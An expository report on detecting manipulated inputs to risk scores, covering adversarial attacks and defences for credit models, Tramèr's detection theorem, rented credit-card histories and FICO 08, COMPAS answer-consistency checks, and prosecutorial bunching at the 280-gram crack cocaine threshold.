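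The false-alarm rates are also somewhat suspect. The researchers removed outliers from the data before training. That is normal practice when building a model, but in a test of anomaly detection it removes many of the honest people the detector would have flagged. They also kept only one field from each group of fields with a correlation above 90%. In a loan file, the amount borrowed and the monthly instalment might well form such a group, and a detector that receives only one of them cannot detect a mismatch between the two.

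Adding two standard deviations is also an unreliable way to set a threshold. If the errors followed a bell curve, this threshold would flag about 2.3% of honest records everywhere, but the actual rates ran from 0.07% to 4.99%. A percentile threshold would have kept the rates closer together.

The autoencoder's design may have contributed to the poor results on the video data. Its middle layer had 64 units, so it had to compress a Twitter record, which has 115 fields. A video record has 23 fields, so the network had more than enough room to copy any record, genuine or not. This can't be the whole explanation, because the isolation forest also did badly on the video data.

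Itzhakev and colleagues report that comparing records with their own class works much better than comparing them with all records, but their evidence comes from a different kind of detector. It uses SHAP values, which divide a model's score into a contribution from each field, and flags a record if any contribution falls outside the range for genuine records. For a random forest on the video data, separate ranges for each class caught 66.6% of the records made by the Boundary attack and 87.6% of those made by HopSkipJump, while a single range for both classes caught none.

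Class-specific ranges can reveal manipulation that overall ranges miss. They are also narrower, so they should flag more honest records, but the comparison includes only detection rates, not false-alarm rates. The class-specific test should always catch at least as much as the overall test, because the range for one class fits inside the range for both classes together. In several cases it caught less, including one where it caught 0% and the overall test caught 13.8%, so the two tests presumably differed in some other way.

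### Little of the evidence comes from credit

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 papers that introduced attacks on models of tabular data. Five were about finance. Only 19 tested their attack against any defence, so most published success rates come from attacks on undefended models. Eleven considered whether the altered records would look plausible, which is roughly what a statistical detector measures. The review left out papers mainly about defences, so these numbers don't show how many detectors exist.

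Only one paper in the review's finance group measured success by how much money the bank would lose. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks rather than a detector. A fraud-detection system in commercial use automatically accepted 6 of the paper's 44 altered transactions.

Niewzwaag and colleagues also find little credit-specific work. Their table of 14 representative earlier studies includes four that deal with both credit risk and adversarial inputs, two of them from 2025. Their own 2026 experiments do not include an anomaly detector. Neither those experiments nor the 2024 framework provides a detection rate or a false-alarm rate measured on forged loan applications.

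### Tramèr's theorem

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt claims of very high detection rates. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered record is almost as hard as scoring it correctly, assuming unlimited computing time.

In the proof, a detector is a model that can either give an answer or flag the input. It is robust for an honest record x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

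- It gives the correct answer for x itself. Flagging x counts as an error, since otherwise a detector that flagged everybody would be perfect.
- For every altered version within distance ε of x, it either gives the correct answer or flags the record.

According to the theorem, anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that always gives an answer and is robust at distance ε/2. The classifier's error rate under attack is no higher than the detector's.

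Suppose a woman earns $30,000 and the correct decision is to refuse her a loan. A detector is robust to changes of up to $10,000 in her stated income, so it refuses or flags her at any stated income from $20,000 to $40,000. She states $35,000, and the detector flags her.

The classifier cannot flag her. Instead, it searches the incomes within $5,000 of the stated one, from $30,000 to $40,000, until it finds one that the detector doesn't flag, and gives the detector's answer for that income. It will always find one, because her true income is in the range. The income it finds is at most $10,000 from her true one, and within that distance the detector refuses any income it doesn't flag. The classifier therefore correctly refuses her.

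The argument fails if she states $38,000. The search then runs from $33,000 to $43,000 and could return $42,000, where the detector's guarantee doesn't hold, so the distance halves. Similarly, an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors in a message as it can detect.

The classifier is slow because it may have to search a huge number of nearby inputs. Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether a claim about a detector is believable, and doesn't suggest using the classifier itself. On a standard set of small images, the best classifiers then available were right about 79% of the time when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. If a detector achieved 90% at 8/255, there would be a classifier that achieves 90% at 4/255, which would be a major breakthrough. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied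 classifiers far better than any that existed. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published detectors.

### What the theorem means for loan records

The theorem holds for any measure of distance, so it applies to tables as well as images. If distance is the number of altered fields, for example, a detector that withstood changes to any four fields would yield a classifier that withstood changes to any two. When a vendor claims that its detector makes a credit model safe against large lies, a lender can ask itself whether it would believe that a model with no detector was safe against lies half as large.

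The check is less informative for tabular records than for images. A good image classifier is nearly always right on unmanipulated inputs, whereas the Luxembourg bank's overdraft model misclassified one honest request in five. These errors count in the theorem, so the classifier it guarantees could be fairly poor. Lending also lacks a long-established record of robust error rates to compare a claim with.

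The proof also requires distance to be the same in both directions. If distance measures the effort of changing a record, this often isn't true in lending, and the proof doesn't apply as it stands. For example, a borrower can run up a card balance in an afternoon but may need a year to pay it off.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. The proof uses a point halfway between the honest record and the altered one. Such points exist for images but not for a field like loan purpose, which has no value halfway between "car" and "wedding". For such fields, a robust classifier may not give the lender a detector that is robust at twice the distance.

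This is no reason to avoid checking a record with its source. If the lender gets the applicant's true income from the tax office, it can easily detect the false figure and score the true one. The theorem concerns protection against every possible alteration within a given distance. A detector that catches half of the clumsy forgeries does not offer that protection, but it may still be worth running.

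### Retraining the model instead

If robust detection is about as hard as robust scoring, a lender might as well try to make the scoring robust. The usual method is adversarial training, the kind of retraining used in the overdraft study. The Lending Club experiments are a good test because Niewzwaag and colleagues trained each model against several attacks and tested it against all of them.

The tests used four attacks, all limited to the six mutable fields. FGSM makes one change in the direction that most helps the attacker, and PGD does the same in many small steps. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the model's output. All three use gradients, which show how the output responds to each field. Salt-and-pepper noise pushes some values to their extremes without using gradients.

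The training data for each retrained model was 80% ordinary records and 20% manipulated ones. The table gives the results for the transformer, the most complex of the three models. Each figure is the probability that the model ranks a borrower who repaid above one who defaulted, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Trained against | No attack | FGSM or PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
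|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| All four | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training against one gradient-based attack also protected well against the others. Training against FGSM worked as well on PGD as on FGSM itself, and it also helped against DeepFool. It did not help against salt-and-pepper noise, where the result was slightly worse than with no retraining. Training against salt-and-pepper noise did not help against the gradient-based attacks either. The researchers repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another US lending platform, and found the same pattern, although the models were less accurate overall on that data.

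The score of 0.980 is suspiciously high because it means the model ranked borrowers better when defaulters were manipulating their records than when everyone was honest. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the FGSM and PGD attacks shift the fields by a fixed amount, and that the retrained model partly learns to recognise this shift. Before retraining, the model approved exactly the same share of good payers with and without these attacks, which suggests that only defaulters' records were changed and that any record with the shift therefore belonged to a defaulter.

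In effect, the model had become an anomaly detector for one kind of forgery. Real applicants lie by different amounts, and some who exaggerate their income still repay, so a lender should not expect anything near 0.980 in practice. The DeepFool results are more believable because that attack makes no fixed shift. Without retraining, the transformer caught 75.9% of defaulters when there was no attack and 50.5% under DeepFool. Training against all four attacks raised the DeepFool figure to 75.6%.

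The researchers conclude that the neural network and the transformer lost little accuracy on unaltered records, and sometimes gained some. Training against FGSM raised the transformer's accuracy on these records from 82.4% to 84.6%, but lowered the share of defaulters it caught from 75.9% to 68.4%. Most borrowers repay, so a model can raise its accuracy by approving more people. The ranking of borrowers hardly changed, so the lender could undo most of the effect by moving its cut-off, though it would not detect the problem from accuracy alone.

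Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend training against several attacks and combining this with plausibility checks and outside verification. The combination makes sense because retraining and detection fail in different ways. A detector's false alarms may fall more heavily on some groups than others, but each alarm gives an employee a record to review and the applicant a chance to explain. A retrained model only gives the suspicious record a lower score. Training against all four attacks did not hurt good payers as a group, since the transformer approved 84.0% of them before and 84.3% after. But an applicant whose honest record resembles a forgery could be refused without even the lender knowing why.

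## FICO scores and rented credit-card histories

The defences tested so far were all designed for cases where someone has altered a figure in the record. In 2007, US firms began renting credit-card histories to customers who wanted to raise their credit scores without altering anything. Every entry in the customer's file was true, so lenders had very little to check.

### How a stranger's history enters a file

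An American cardholder can add someone else, such as a spouse or a teenage child, as an authorized user. The authorized user may spend on the card but has no legal duty to pay the bill. Card issuers generally report every authorized user to the credit bureaus, and the account's entire history then appears in the user's file, even if the cardholder added them recently.

In *Credit Where None is Due?* (2010), the Federal Reserve economists Avery, Brevoort and Canner describe how firms turned this into a product, known as piggybacking. A customer paid $1,000 to $2,000, and the firm found a cardholder with a good record who would add a stranger to their account for part of the fee. The customer received the account's history but not the card or its number. A cardholder could earn about $200 a month this way, but took a risk, because a customer who got a card directly from the bank could legally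 run up charges on it.

Customers wanted a higher FICO score, which ranges from 300 to 850. Fair Isaac designs the score, and the credit bureaus supply it to lenders. Insurance Journal (2007) reported that, according to Fair Isaac, 90% of the largest US banks based loan decisions on it. A rented account can improve a customer's payment history, outstanding debt and length of credit history. These contribute about 35%, 30% and 15% of the score respectively, according to testimony by Thomas Quinn, a Fair Isaac vice president, in the House Committee on Financial Services' *What Borrowers Need to Know About Credit Scoring Models and Credit Scores* (2008).

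Suppose a woman has one credit card, a year old, with a $1,000 limit and a $900 balance, so she is using 90% of her credit. A firm then gets her added to a 16-year-old card with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. Her file now shows that she is using $901 of $16,000 in credit, or about 6%, and the average age of her accounts has risen from one year to eight and a half.

Her file would pass a validity check, because all its figures agree. A rule against accounts older than the borrower's adult life would not help, because it would also flag legitimate users, such as a 20-year-old on a card her mother opened when she was four. Checking with the card issuer would not help either, since the issuer would confirm the balance, the payment history and that she is an authorized user. The entry is also too common to stand out, because more than a third of scoreable files contain one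 like it.

The score assumes that people who share a card have some real financial connection, which is false when the card history is rented. A normal record reflects such a connection, but the credit file has no field showing whether one exists.

### From ignoring the accounts to discounting them

Fair Isaac first responded in June 2007 by announcing that its next formula, FICO 08, would ignore authorized-user accounts altogether, to protect lenders from "a new kind of credit repair service". Inman (2007), a property news outlet, reported the decision on 5 June. Lenders were to get the new score from September.

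This rule needed no detector or threshold, and a firm could not get around it by finding better accounts to rent. It also had a precedent, since Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, was telling lenders that piggybacking had never affected its own Risk Score 3.0 or VantageScore, a competitor to FICO. But the rule treated every authorized user like someone who had paid to be added to a stranger's account. Insurance Journal pointed out that students and spouses who relied on these accounts to build credit could lose that benefit.

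Spouses also posed a legal problem. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires a lender that considers credit history to include accounts that both spouses may use. The Federal Reserve wrote the rule after women complained that they could not get credit because the bureaus had filed joint accounts under their husbands' names. Issuers generally do not mark which authorized users are spouses, so the surest way for a lender to include every spouse is to include all authorized users.

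Lenders raised this objection with Fair Isaac shortly before the final version was due, according to American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08*. Quinn told the House subcommittee on 29 July 2008 that the company had consulted the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and would keep authorized-user accounts after all. Two days later, Fair Isaac (2008) announced a patent-pending method that would reduce the effect of tampering while letting "spouses and other genuine authorized users" benefit. The company estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorized users.

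VantageScore continued to exclude these accounts. Regulation B places the duty on the lender, not the designer of the score, so a lender using VantageScore could presumably meet it by considering a spouse's accounts separately.

### How far a rented account moves a score

Avery and colleagues used about 300,000 credit records from the bureau TransUnion, a nationally representative sample from June 2003, updated in December 2004. The researchers found no commercial scoring formula in the records that they could use, so they relied on a model that Federal Reserve staff had built following industry practice. Its scores are percentiles from 0 to 100, and one point equals roughly five FICO points.

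Of the 232,467 people whom the model could score, 35.0% had at least one authorized-user account. The share was 53.6% among married women, 42.9% among married men and 20.1% among people under 30. The sample predates the rental firms, so presumably almost none of these people had rented their credit-card histories.

The accounts hardly affected most authorized users' scores. Including them raised the average authorized user's score by 0.49 points, and the median change was zero. The researchers then simulated a rental by adding one account to everyone's file. It was 16 years old, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and a perfect payment record.

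| Group | Average score before | Average gain | Gain in FICO points, roughly | Subprime borrowers who moved up a category or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 35 | 27.9% |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 44.6 | 19.4 | 97 | 50.4% |
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 112 | 43.0% |
| More than ten accounts of their own | 53.7 | 3.5 | 17 | 18.6% |
| Two or more delinquencies in two years | 11.3 | 5.8 | 29 | 7.9% |

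Renting an account raises scores much more for people with little credit history than for people with a bad one. A perfect account can dominate a file that has only two other entries, but it does not erase recent missed payments. About 1% of people lost points, mostly because the extra account moved them from the formula for thin files (those with very few entries) to one that penalized their other entries more heavily.

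The simulated account may understate what a customer could gain, though the researchers regard it as a reasonable upper bound. According to a TransUnion paper they cite, the rental firms' accounts often had limits above $50,000, and a customer with enough money could rent two.

Press reports gave much larger numbers. Under the older formulas, an authorized-user account could add as much as 400 points, according to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*. That is nearly three-quarters of the FICO scale's range, so it can only describe an extreme case. FICO (formerly Fair Isaac) later ran simulations for the FTC's case against RCA Credit Services, a firm that promoted rented accounts. The simulations showed that such accounts rarely lifted a low score into the 700s within a short time. This fits the Federal Reserve results, in which only 0.7% of subprime borrowers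 moved up to prime. But a much smaller increase is enough for a borrower who is 20 points below a lender's cut-off.

### What the blunt rule would have cost

Avery and colleagues also rebuilt their model without any authorized-user accounts, which is close to what Fair Isaac had planned. The average authorized user lost 0.30 points. Married women lost 0.28 points, slightly more than the 0.04 married men lost, but still had higher scores afterwards. By 2003 the original reason for the rule largely no longer applied, because married women and married men both had an average of about 16.7 accounts of their own.

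Ignoring authorized-user accounts mainly hurt people with few accounts. Authorized users with two or fewer accounts of their own lost an average of 5.2 points on the study's scale, and 37% of them lost more than 7.5 points, which is nearly 40 FICO points. These figures leave out people whose files contained only authorized-user accounts, because the study didn't count those files as scoreable. A lender that ignored these accounts would have nothing to score those people on.

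Fair Isaac said in 2007 that FICO 08 would predict better than its predecessor even without authorized-user accounts. That may well have been true, but it compares a new formula with an old one. The Federal Reserve researchers compared the same model with and without the accounts, using a standard measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones. Without the accounts, that measure fell from 57.1 to 57.0 for everyone and from 42.7 to 40.2 for people with thin files. Honest authorized-user accounts therefore help a little in predicting who will repay, mostly where lenders have little other information, and each rented account would make them less predictive.

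Judging only by these averages, the blunt rule looks like a tolerable way to stop piggybacking. But it would have most hurt people with short credit records who were legitimately listed on a relative's card, and they are also the hardest to tell apart from the firms' most promising customers.

### Telling a relative from a paying stranger

Fair Isaac has disclosed what its method is meant to achieve, but in its 2008 announcement it named none of the features the method uses. The possibilities below are inferences from the data credit bureaus hold, including names, current and previous addresses, account histories and lenders' enquiries.

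| Possible signal | Why a paying stranger might stand out | Honest users with the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| No address in common, now or in the past | Strangers have never lived together | A niece who has always lived in another state |
| Different surnames | Firms match customers to cardholders by price and quality | Wives who kept their names, stepchildren, unmarried couples |
| Many users joining and leaving one card | The cardholder rents it out repeatedly | A large family with several children starting college |
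| Account appears just before a loan application | The customer is paying for that loan | A daughter whose parents are helping her to get a first mortgage |
| Account much older than the user's own | Firms look for old accounts | Most authorized users |

The last signal, an account that looks too old for its user, is the most obvious and probably the worst, because a parent's card looks the same. In the Federal Reserve sample, authorized-user cards were on average 101 months old, compared with 41 months for the same people's own cards. For those under 30, the averages were 59 and 12 months.

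Turnover among a card's authorized users is a more promising signal. To earn $200 a month from fees of at most $2,000, a cardholder needs more than one customer a year, even before the firm takes its share, and few families change their authorized users that often. A firm that knew about this test could keep each customer on the card for longer, but it would then earn less from each account. It could also evade a surname test by matching customers with cardholders who share a common surname such as Smith, but a history of shared addresses would be harder to fake.

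But some of these signals may not have been available to FICO 08. At the same 2008 hearing, Stan Oliai of the bureau Experian said that a credit score uses only the information in the credit report. The cardholder's address and the card's other users are in other people's reports, so a bureau would have to link the files before calculating the score. A formula that works on one report at a time would have to rely on patterns within it, such as authorized-user accounts outnumbering the person's own. This test would again affect people new to credit the most, because 7.3% of people with two or fewer accounts of their own had such a file, compared with 1.3% of the whole Federal Reserve sample.

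A simpler explanation is that FICO 08 gives every authorized-user account less weight. American Banker reported that the revised score would give authorized users a much smaller boost than earlier versions did, and did not limit this to strangers who paid to be added. Avery and colleagues also describe the change as placing less weight on these accounts. A general discount would make renting less profitable without identifying anybody who rents, and spouses would still get some benefit, as Fair Isaac promised. It would be a change to the score rather than anomaly detection. The public descriptions are compatible with a discount, a detector or both.

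If there is a detector, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean wrongly discounting the accounts of half a million of the 50 million legitimate users. Fair Isaac's announcement gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a detection rate. When TransUnion introduced the new score, it said only that the technology "materially reduces" the potential effect of abuse.

### The position in 2026

The rules that made piggybacking possible are still in force as of August 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* requires lenders that use credit history to consider accounts that both spouses may use. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.10* lets card issuers report all authorized-user accounts in the same way, whether or not the two people are married, so a stranger's account can look the same as a spouse's in a credit file.

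Issuers could close much of the gap themselves by reporting only authorized users who are spouses. They must report spouses, but America's Credit Unions' *Authorized Users on Credit Cards and Credit Reporting* concludes that they do not appear to have the same duty for anyone else. A rented account would then reach the customer's file only if someone lied to the issuer about being married. However, children and unmarried partners would lose a common way to start a credit history.

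Enforcement has had some success. According to FICO, the court decided six of the seven counts against RCA Credit Services without a trial. But a case against a firm that advertises does little to identify the customers already in the bureaus' files. Avery and colleagues judged it "difficult if not impossible" to identify them because of how bureaus receive and store the data, so nobody can work out from the files how common renting is. Without that base rate, a lender cannot tell whether most of the accounts that its score discounts belong to renters or to families.

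A loan officer could ask whose card it is and learn how the applicant is related to the cardholder. The lender would have to verify the answer, however, and Regulation B generally requires lenders to judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards. Applicants can also raise the matter themselves, because the regulation requires lenders to consider, on request, information suggesting that a credit history misrepresents their creditworthiness. But a discount inside a score doesn't flag the application for review. If a woman's score fell because the formula gave her husband's card little weight, and the lender refused her, she might learn that her credit history was too short but would have no particular reason to mention that she was married.

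## Criminal justice: checking answers and official records

A credit file consists mostly of what lenders report. A risk assessment in criminal justice also depends on what the person says in an interview and what an official writes down. The recidivism instrument COMPAS checks each person's answers for signs of lying or carelessness. To check officials' records, analysts instead look for an unusually large number of records just past a legal threshold.

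### Where the answers in COMPAS come from

The company Northpointe, now called equivant, first developed COMPAS in 1998. Its manual for staff, *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), explains that the software compares each person with a norm group of other offenders and reports the results as deciles from 1 to 10. A person with a score of 4 is rated riskier than about 30% of the group and less risky than 60%. Scores of 1–4 typically count as low risk, 5–7 as moderate and 8–10 as high.

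Since February 2014, probation agents in Michigan have completed a COMPAS assessment with every presentence report, which describes the defendant to the judge before sentencing. According to the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), agents collect the official data and interview the defendant. The department uses the scores to set the level of supervision and choose programmes, but says they do not drive its recommendation for or against prison. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answer the COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive in jail.

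The questions come from Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009). Staff can answer some from official records, such as the number of past arrests. Others require the interviewer's judgment, such as whether the person is a suspected gang member. The rest depend on what the person says, including how many of their friends have been to prison and whether they lose their temper easily.

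A few questions on the form include a simple check. The interviewer and the person both answer a question about gang membership, so staff can compare the answers. Other questions cover whether the person can verify their employer and address, which is a basic check on the source of the information.

Not every answer affects the risk scores. In the 2009 list, the general recidivism score combines criminal history, work and education, and drug problems. Questions about temper count toward other scales, which mainly guide treatment. A defendant would therefore lower the recidivism score more by falsely claiming to have a job than by claiming to be calm.

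### Two checks on the answers

The practitioner's guide describes a Lie Scale and a Random Responding test. The Lie Scale uses questions about everyday feelings, such as being unhappy or angry, with "never" among the answers. Almost everyone has felt unhappy at some point, so answering "never" suggests the person is lying or not paying attention. A pattern of extreme answers triggers an alert.

The Random Responding test uses 37 pairs of questions whose answers usually go together. The guide gives neither the pairs nor the formula, but the questionnaire has an obvious candidate: "I have a short temper and can get angry quickly" and "I almost never lose my temper". Each has five answers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The second statement means roughly the opposite of the first, so a simple check would reverse its answer by subtracting it from 6. If a is the answer about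 a short temper and b is the answer about almost never losing it, then:

inconsistency = |a − (6 − b)|

Here are four invented people:

| Person | Short temper (a) | Almost never loses temper (b) | b reversed | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and honest | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest but unsure | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Agrees with every statement | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Violent, claims to be calm | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

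The check then adds up the results for all the pairs. Someone who picks answers at random would average 1.6 per pair, or about 59 in total if all 37 pairs had five answer options. If attentive people averaged 0.7, their total would be about 26. Someone who answered half the pairs attentively and the rest at random would get about 43, which is harder to distinguish from the total of an honest but muddled person. The liar in the last row gets the same result as the calm man because the lie is consistent.

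Northpointe set the cut-off to flag the 5% of respondents with the most inconsistent answers. The guide says that this "allows for a reliable true positive rate", but the cut-off determines only how many people the test flags. If 1,000 people fill in the form, the test flags 50. If only ten of the 1,000 answered at random, at least 40 of the flags are false alarms. If 200 answered at random, the test misses at least 150 of them.

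The guide's description of the two checks cites no study of how well either works. The Michigan manual reports that an independent study in 2010 found stable COMPAS scores when people took the assessment twice, with an average correlation of at least 0.8. This suggests that mood changes don't much affect the scores of people who answer honestly, but someone who tells the same lie both times also gets a stable score.

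The equivant web page *Are Validated Assessments Worth the Hype?* says "we'll know" if someone tries to game the test or answers at random. This claim is much too strong, since even equivant's own guide says that carelessness could explain an alert on the Lie Scale. The web page also describes the checks as measures of data quality, unrelated to validity in the scientific sense.

In tests of a similar check on a short questionnaire about psychopathic traits in young people, a randomly generated form got a higher inconsistency score than a real one 85–90% of the time. When only half of the answers were random, the figure fell to 75–82%. Such a check is therefore useful for deciding whom to ask again, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty.

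### What staff do with a flagged form

The guide lets staff override the software's recommended supervision level when they think it is too high or too low. Its examples of aggravating factors include a serious offence, gang membership and concerns about either of the two checks. An alert can therefore lead to closer supervision. Neither the description of the checks nor the advice on overrides suggests reading the questions aloud, repeating them or asking the person to explain.

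Random answers provide almost no information about risk in either direction, so it makes little sense to treat them as an aggravating factor. They can also raise some scores without an override. Michigan's scale for criminal attitudes has ten questions with five possible answers each, and among 47,679 people the average total was 22.1, with a standard deviation of 5.55. Random answers would average 30, almost one and a half standard deviations higher. Someone who couldn't follow the questions could therefore appear to have unusually criminal attitudes, and an override would then penalize them a second time for the same confusion.

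The guide gives more sensible advice about another kind of anomaly. COMPAS also sorts people into eight typical patterns of offending, but some people fit none of them or fall between two. For these people, the guide tells staff to ignore the category or use it only as a starting point for a more individual reading of the case. Staff could treat a flagged form the same way.

### Confusion looks a lot like deceit

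People facing a sentence have a reason to lie, but the clearest figures on prisoners' answers measure inattention. In two groups of inmates who took the MMPI-2, a long personality questionnaire, 15–21% gave inattentive, inconsistent or random answers. If the share were the same for COMPAS, a cut-off that flags 5% of people would miss at least two-thirds of those who answered this way. The share for COMPAS may be lower, since the MMPI-2 is much longer and gives people more time to lose interest.

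Some of those inmates may have struggled to read the questions. Offenders read less well than the general population on average, and prisons may require them to take a questionnaire they don't care about. Someone who misses the word "never" in "I almost never lose my temper" will contradict themselves without meaning to. A person with little English who agrees with everything produces the same contradiction, as in the third row of the table. Mental illness could also lead to contradictions by making it hard to concentrate. The 15–21% figure does not separate these causes, so it is not a rate of dishonesty.

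In an interview, the agent can notice that someone has misunderstood a question, but a defendant may be less willing to admit drug use to the agent who is writing his presentence report. An easy next step would be to take the questions that got contradictory answers and ask them again in plainer words. That should clear up most contradictions caused by confusion, though a careful liar's answers would have been consistent from the start.

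### Looking for a pile-up at the threshold

Neither check covers the official records, which staff generally treat as the trusted source even though officials make choices when they create them. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, warn that many studies of sentencing take the facts of a case as given, although those facts result from discretionary charging, plea bargaining and fact-finding.

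A bunching test can detect some of these choices even when no single record looks odd. If the law becomes much harsher at a threshold and officials can influence the number recorded, records may pile up just past the threshold. The analyst estimates how many records would fall there if the threshold didn't exist, and subtracts that from the actual count.

Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, applied this test to US federal crack cocaine cases. Until 2010, 50 grams triggered a ten-year mandatory minimum sentence. The Fair Sentencing Act then raised the threshold to 280 grams. This helped the analysis because 280 grams had no special legal importance before 2010, so the earlier cases show how often that amount occurs without a threshold there. A pile-up at 50 grams would be much weaker evidence, since people tend to record round numbers.

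Prosecutors can legally influence the recorded amount because the sentence depends on all the drugs a defendant was responsible for trafficking, not only those police seized. Informants can testify to further sales, and in a conspiracy case the court can attribute the whole group's total to each member. A prosecutor who wants to reach 280 grams can therefore look for more evidence without fabricating any.

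### How many cases were out of place

Tuttle compared 41,253 cases from before the change with 9,020 from 2011 to 2015, and counted those with at least 280 but less than 290 grams. Multiplying the study's rates by the number of later cases gives the following approximate counts:

| | All defendants | White | Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after the change | 9,020 | 544 | 8,476 |
| Share at 280–290 g, before | 0.49% | 0.31% | 0.50% |
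| Share at 280–290 g, after | 3.81% | 1.66% | 3.94% |
| Expected cases at the old rate | 44 | 2 | 43 |
| Actual cases | 343 | 9 | 334 |
| Excess | 299 | 7 | 292 |

For all defendants, the old rate of 0.49% would have put 44 of the 9,020 later cases in this range. The actual number was 343, an excess of 299, or 87% of the cases in the range.

That is strong evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show which 299 cases were affected. A defendant with a recorded 284 grams could be one of the 44 who would have been there anyway. A COMPAS alert does identify a particular person, but it is only weak evidence that anything is wrong with the form.

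The increase for Black and Hispanic defendants was about two and a half times the increase for white defendants. The white figure is based on only about nine cases, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance. Tuttle tested this by repeatedly assigning white defendants to the range at the rate for Black and Hispanic defendants. Only six of 500 trials produced a gap as large as the real one.

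After 2010, defendants with 270–280 grams received an average sentence of 9.6 years, while those with 280–290 grams received 11.4 years. The Fair Sentencing Act shortened crack cocaine sentences by about 1.3 years on average, but it would have shortened them further without the bunching.

### Other explanations for the pile-up

The statistics blog StatsChat (2020) points out that 280 grams is a rounder number than it looks, because it is about ten ounces. Dealers might like to carry ten-ounce loads. But they would presumably have liked them before 2010 too, when such cases were rare, and drug seizures show no pile-up at that weight in the later period either. Tuttle also tested several other explanations:

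| Explanation | What it predicts | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers or police changed their behaviour | More seizures at 280 g | No pile-up in seizures |
| Local authorities sent their larger cases to federal court | Fewer large cases in state records | No change in Florida, the state tested |
| Lawyers bargained larger amounts down to 280 g | Fewer cases above 290 g, and less bunching at trial | No fall above 290 g, and more bunching at trial |

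The missing cases were mostly below the new threshold. The share of cases between 50 and 280 grams fell by about 2.7 percentage points, enough to account for 80% of the increase at 280–290 grams. The 80% estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 114%, but it suggests prosecutors were raising amounts rather than lowering them.

Even so, a higher recorded amount may be accurate. Before 2010, a prosecutor who could prove 150 grams had already passed the threshold and had little reason to look for more. After 2010, the prosecutor had a strong reason to find another 130 grams, which the defendant may really have sold. Tuttle argues that if prosecutors had been recording only what they needed, most of the excess should have come from cases just above 50 grams, but the share at 50–60 grams fell by only about half a percentage point. That is evidence against prosecutors having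 recorded only the minimum, but not against their having stopped at whatever amount the evidence readily showed.

A Supreme Court ruling provides some evidence of how well supported the new figures were. Before *Alleyne v. United States* in June 2013, a judge could accept a drug quantity that was more likely than not to be correct. Afterwards, a jury had to find beyond a reasonable doubt any quantity that triggered a mandatory minimum. In prosecutors' case files, the share of cases at 280–290 grams fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016. If all these amounts had been backed by strong evidence, the stricter standard should have made little difference.

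The timing is less certain than it appears from those averages. Tuttle compared cases within 130 days of the ruling with cases from the same dates in other years and found a drop of 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 9. Within 60 days the drop was 13 points, with a standard error of 12, which could easily be chance. In an August 2013 memo, the Attorney General also told prosecutors not to charge threshold amounts against some non-violent defendants with little criminal history. But about two-thirds of the defendants at 280–290 grams had too much criminal history to qualify, so the memo probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

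### Which prosecutors, and why the racial gap

The same pile-up appears in the prosecutors' own case files, which is the main reason for attributing it to prosecutors. But Tuttle reports in an earlier appendix that the drug weight was missing from 59% of cases before 2010 and 69% afterwards. Among cases with a recorded weight, the share at 280–290 grams rose by 7.8 percentage points. Treating every missing weight as outside that range reduces the increase to 2.4 points, so the pile-up remains, but its size in these files is uncertain.

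Among prosecutors with at least ten drug cases after 2010, about 30% had more cases in the range than the old rate would predict. One case was usually enough to put a prosecutor in this group, and that is far too little evidence to accuse anyone. Two statistical methods that allow for chance and for differences between cases gave estimates of 22–30%. The pattern also seems to depend on the individual prosecutor. Prosecutors who had many cases just above 50 grams before 2010 also had more just above 280 grams afterwards, and those who moved to another district tended to continue the pattern there.

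The bunching is concentrated in conspiracy cases, where prosecutors have the most room to add to the total. Among defendants who faced a conspiracy charge, the share recorded with 280–290 grams rose by 7.4 percentage points for Black and Hispanic defendants and 2.9 for white defendants. Among defendants without that charge, the share rose by 0.9 points for Black and Hispanic defendants and did not rise for white defendants. An auditor with limited time could therefore start with the conspiracy files and compare each recorded amount with the evidence for it.

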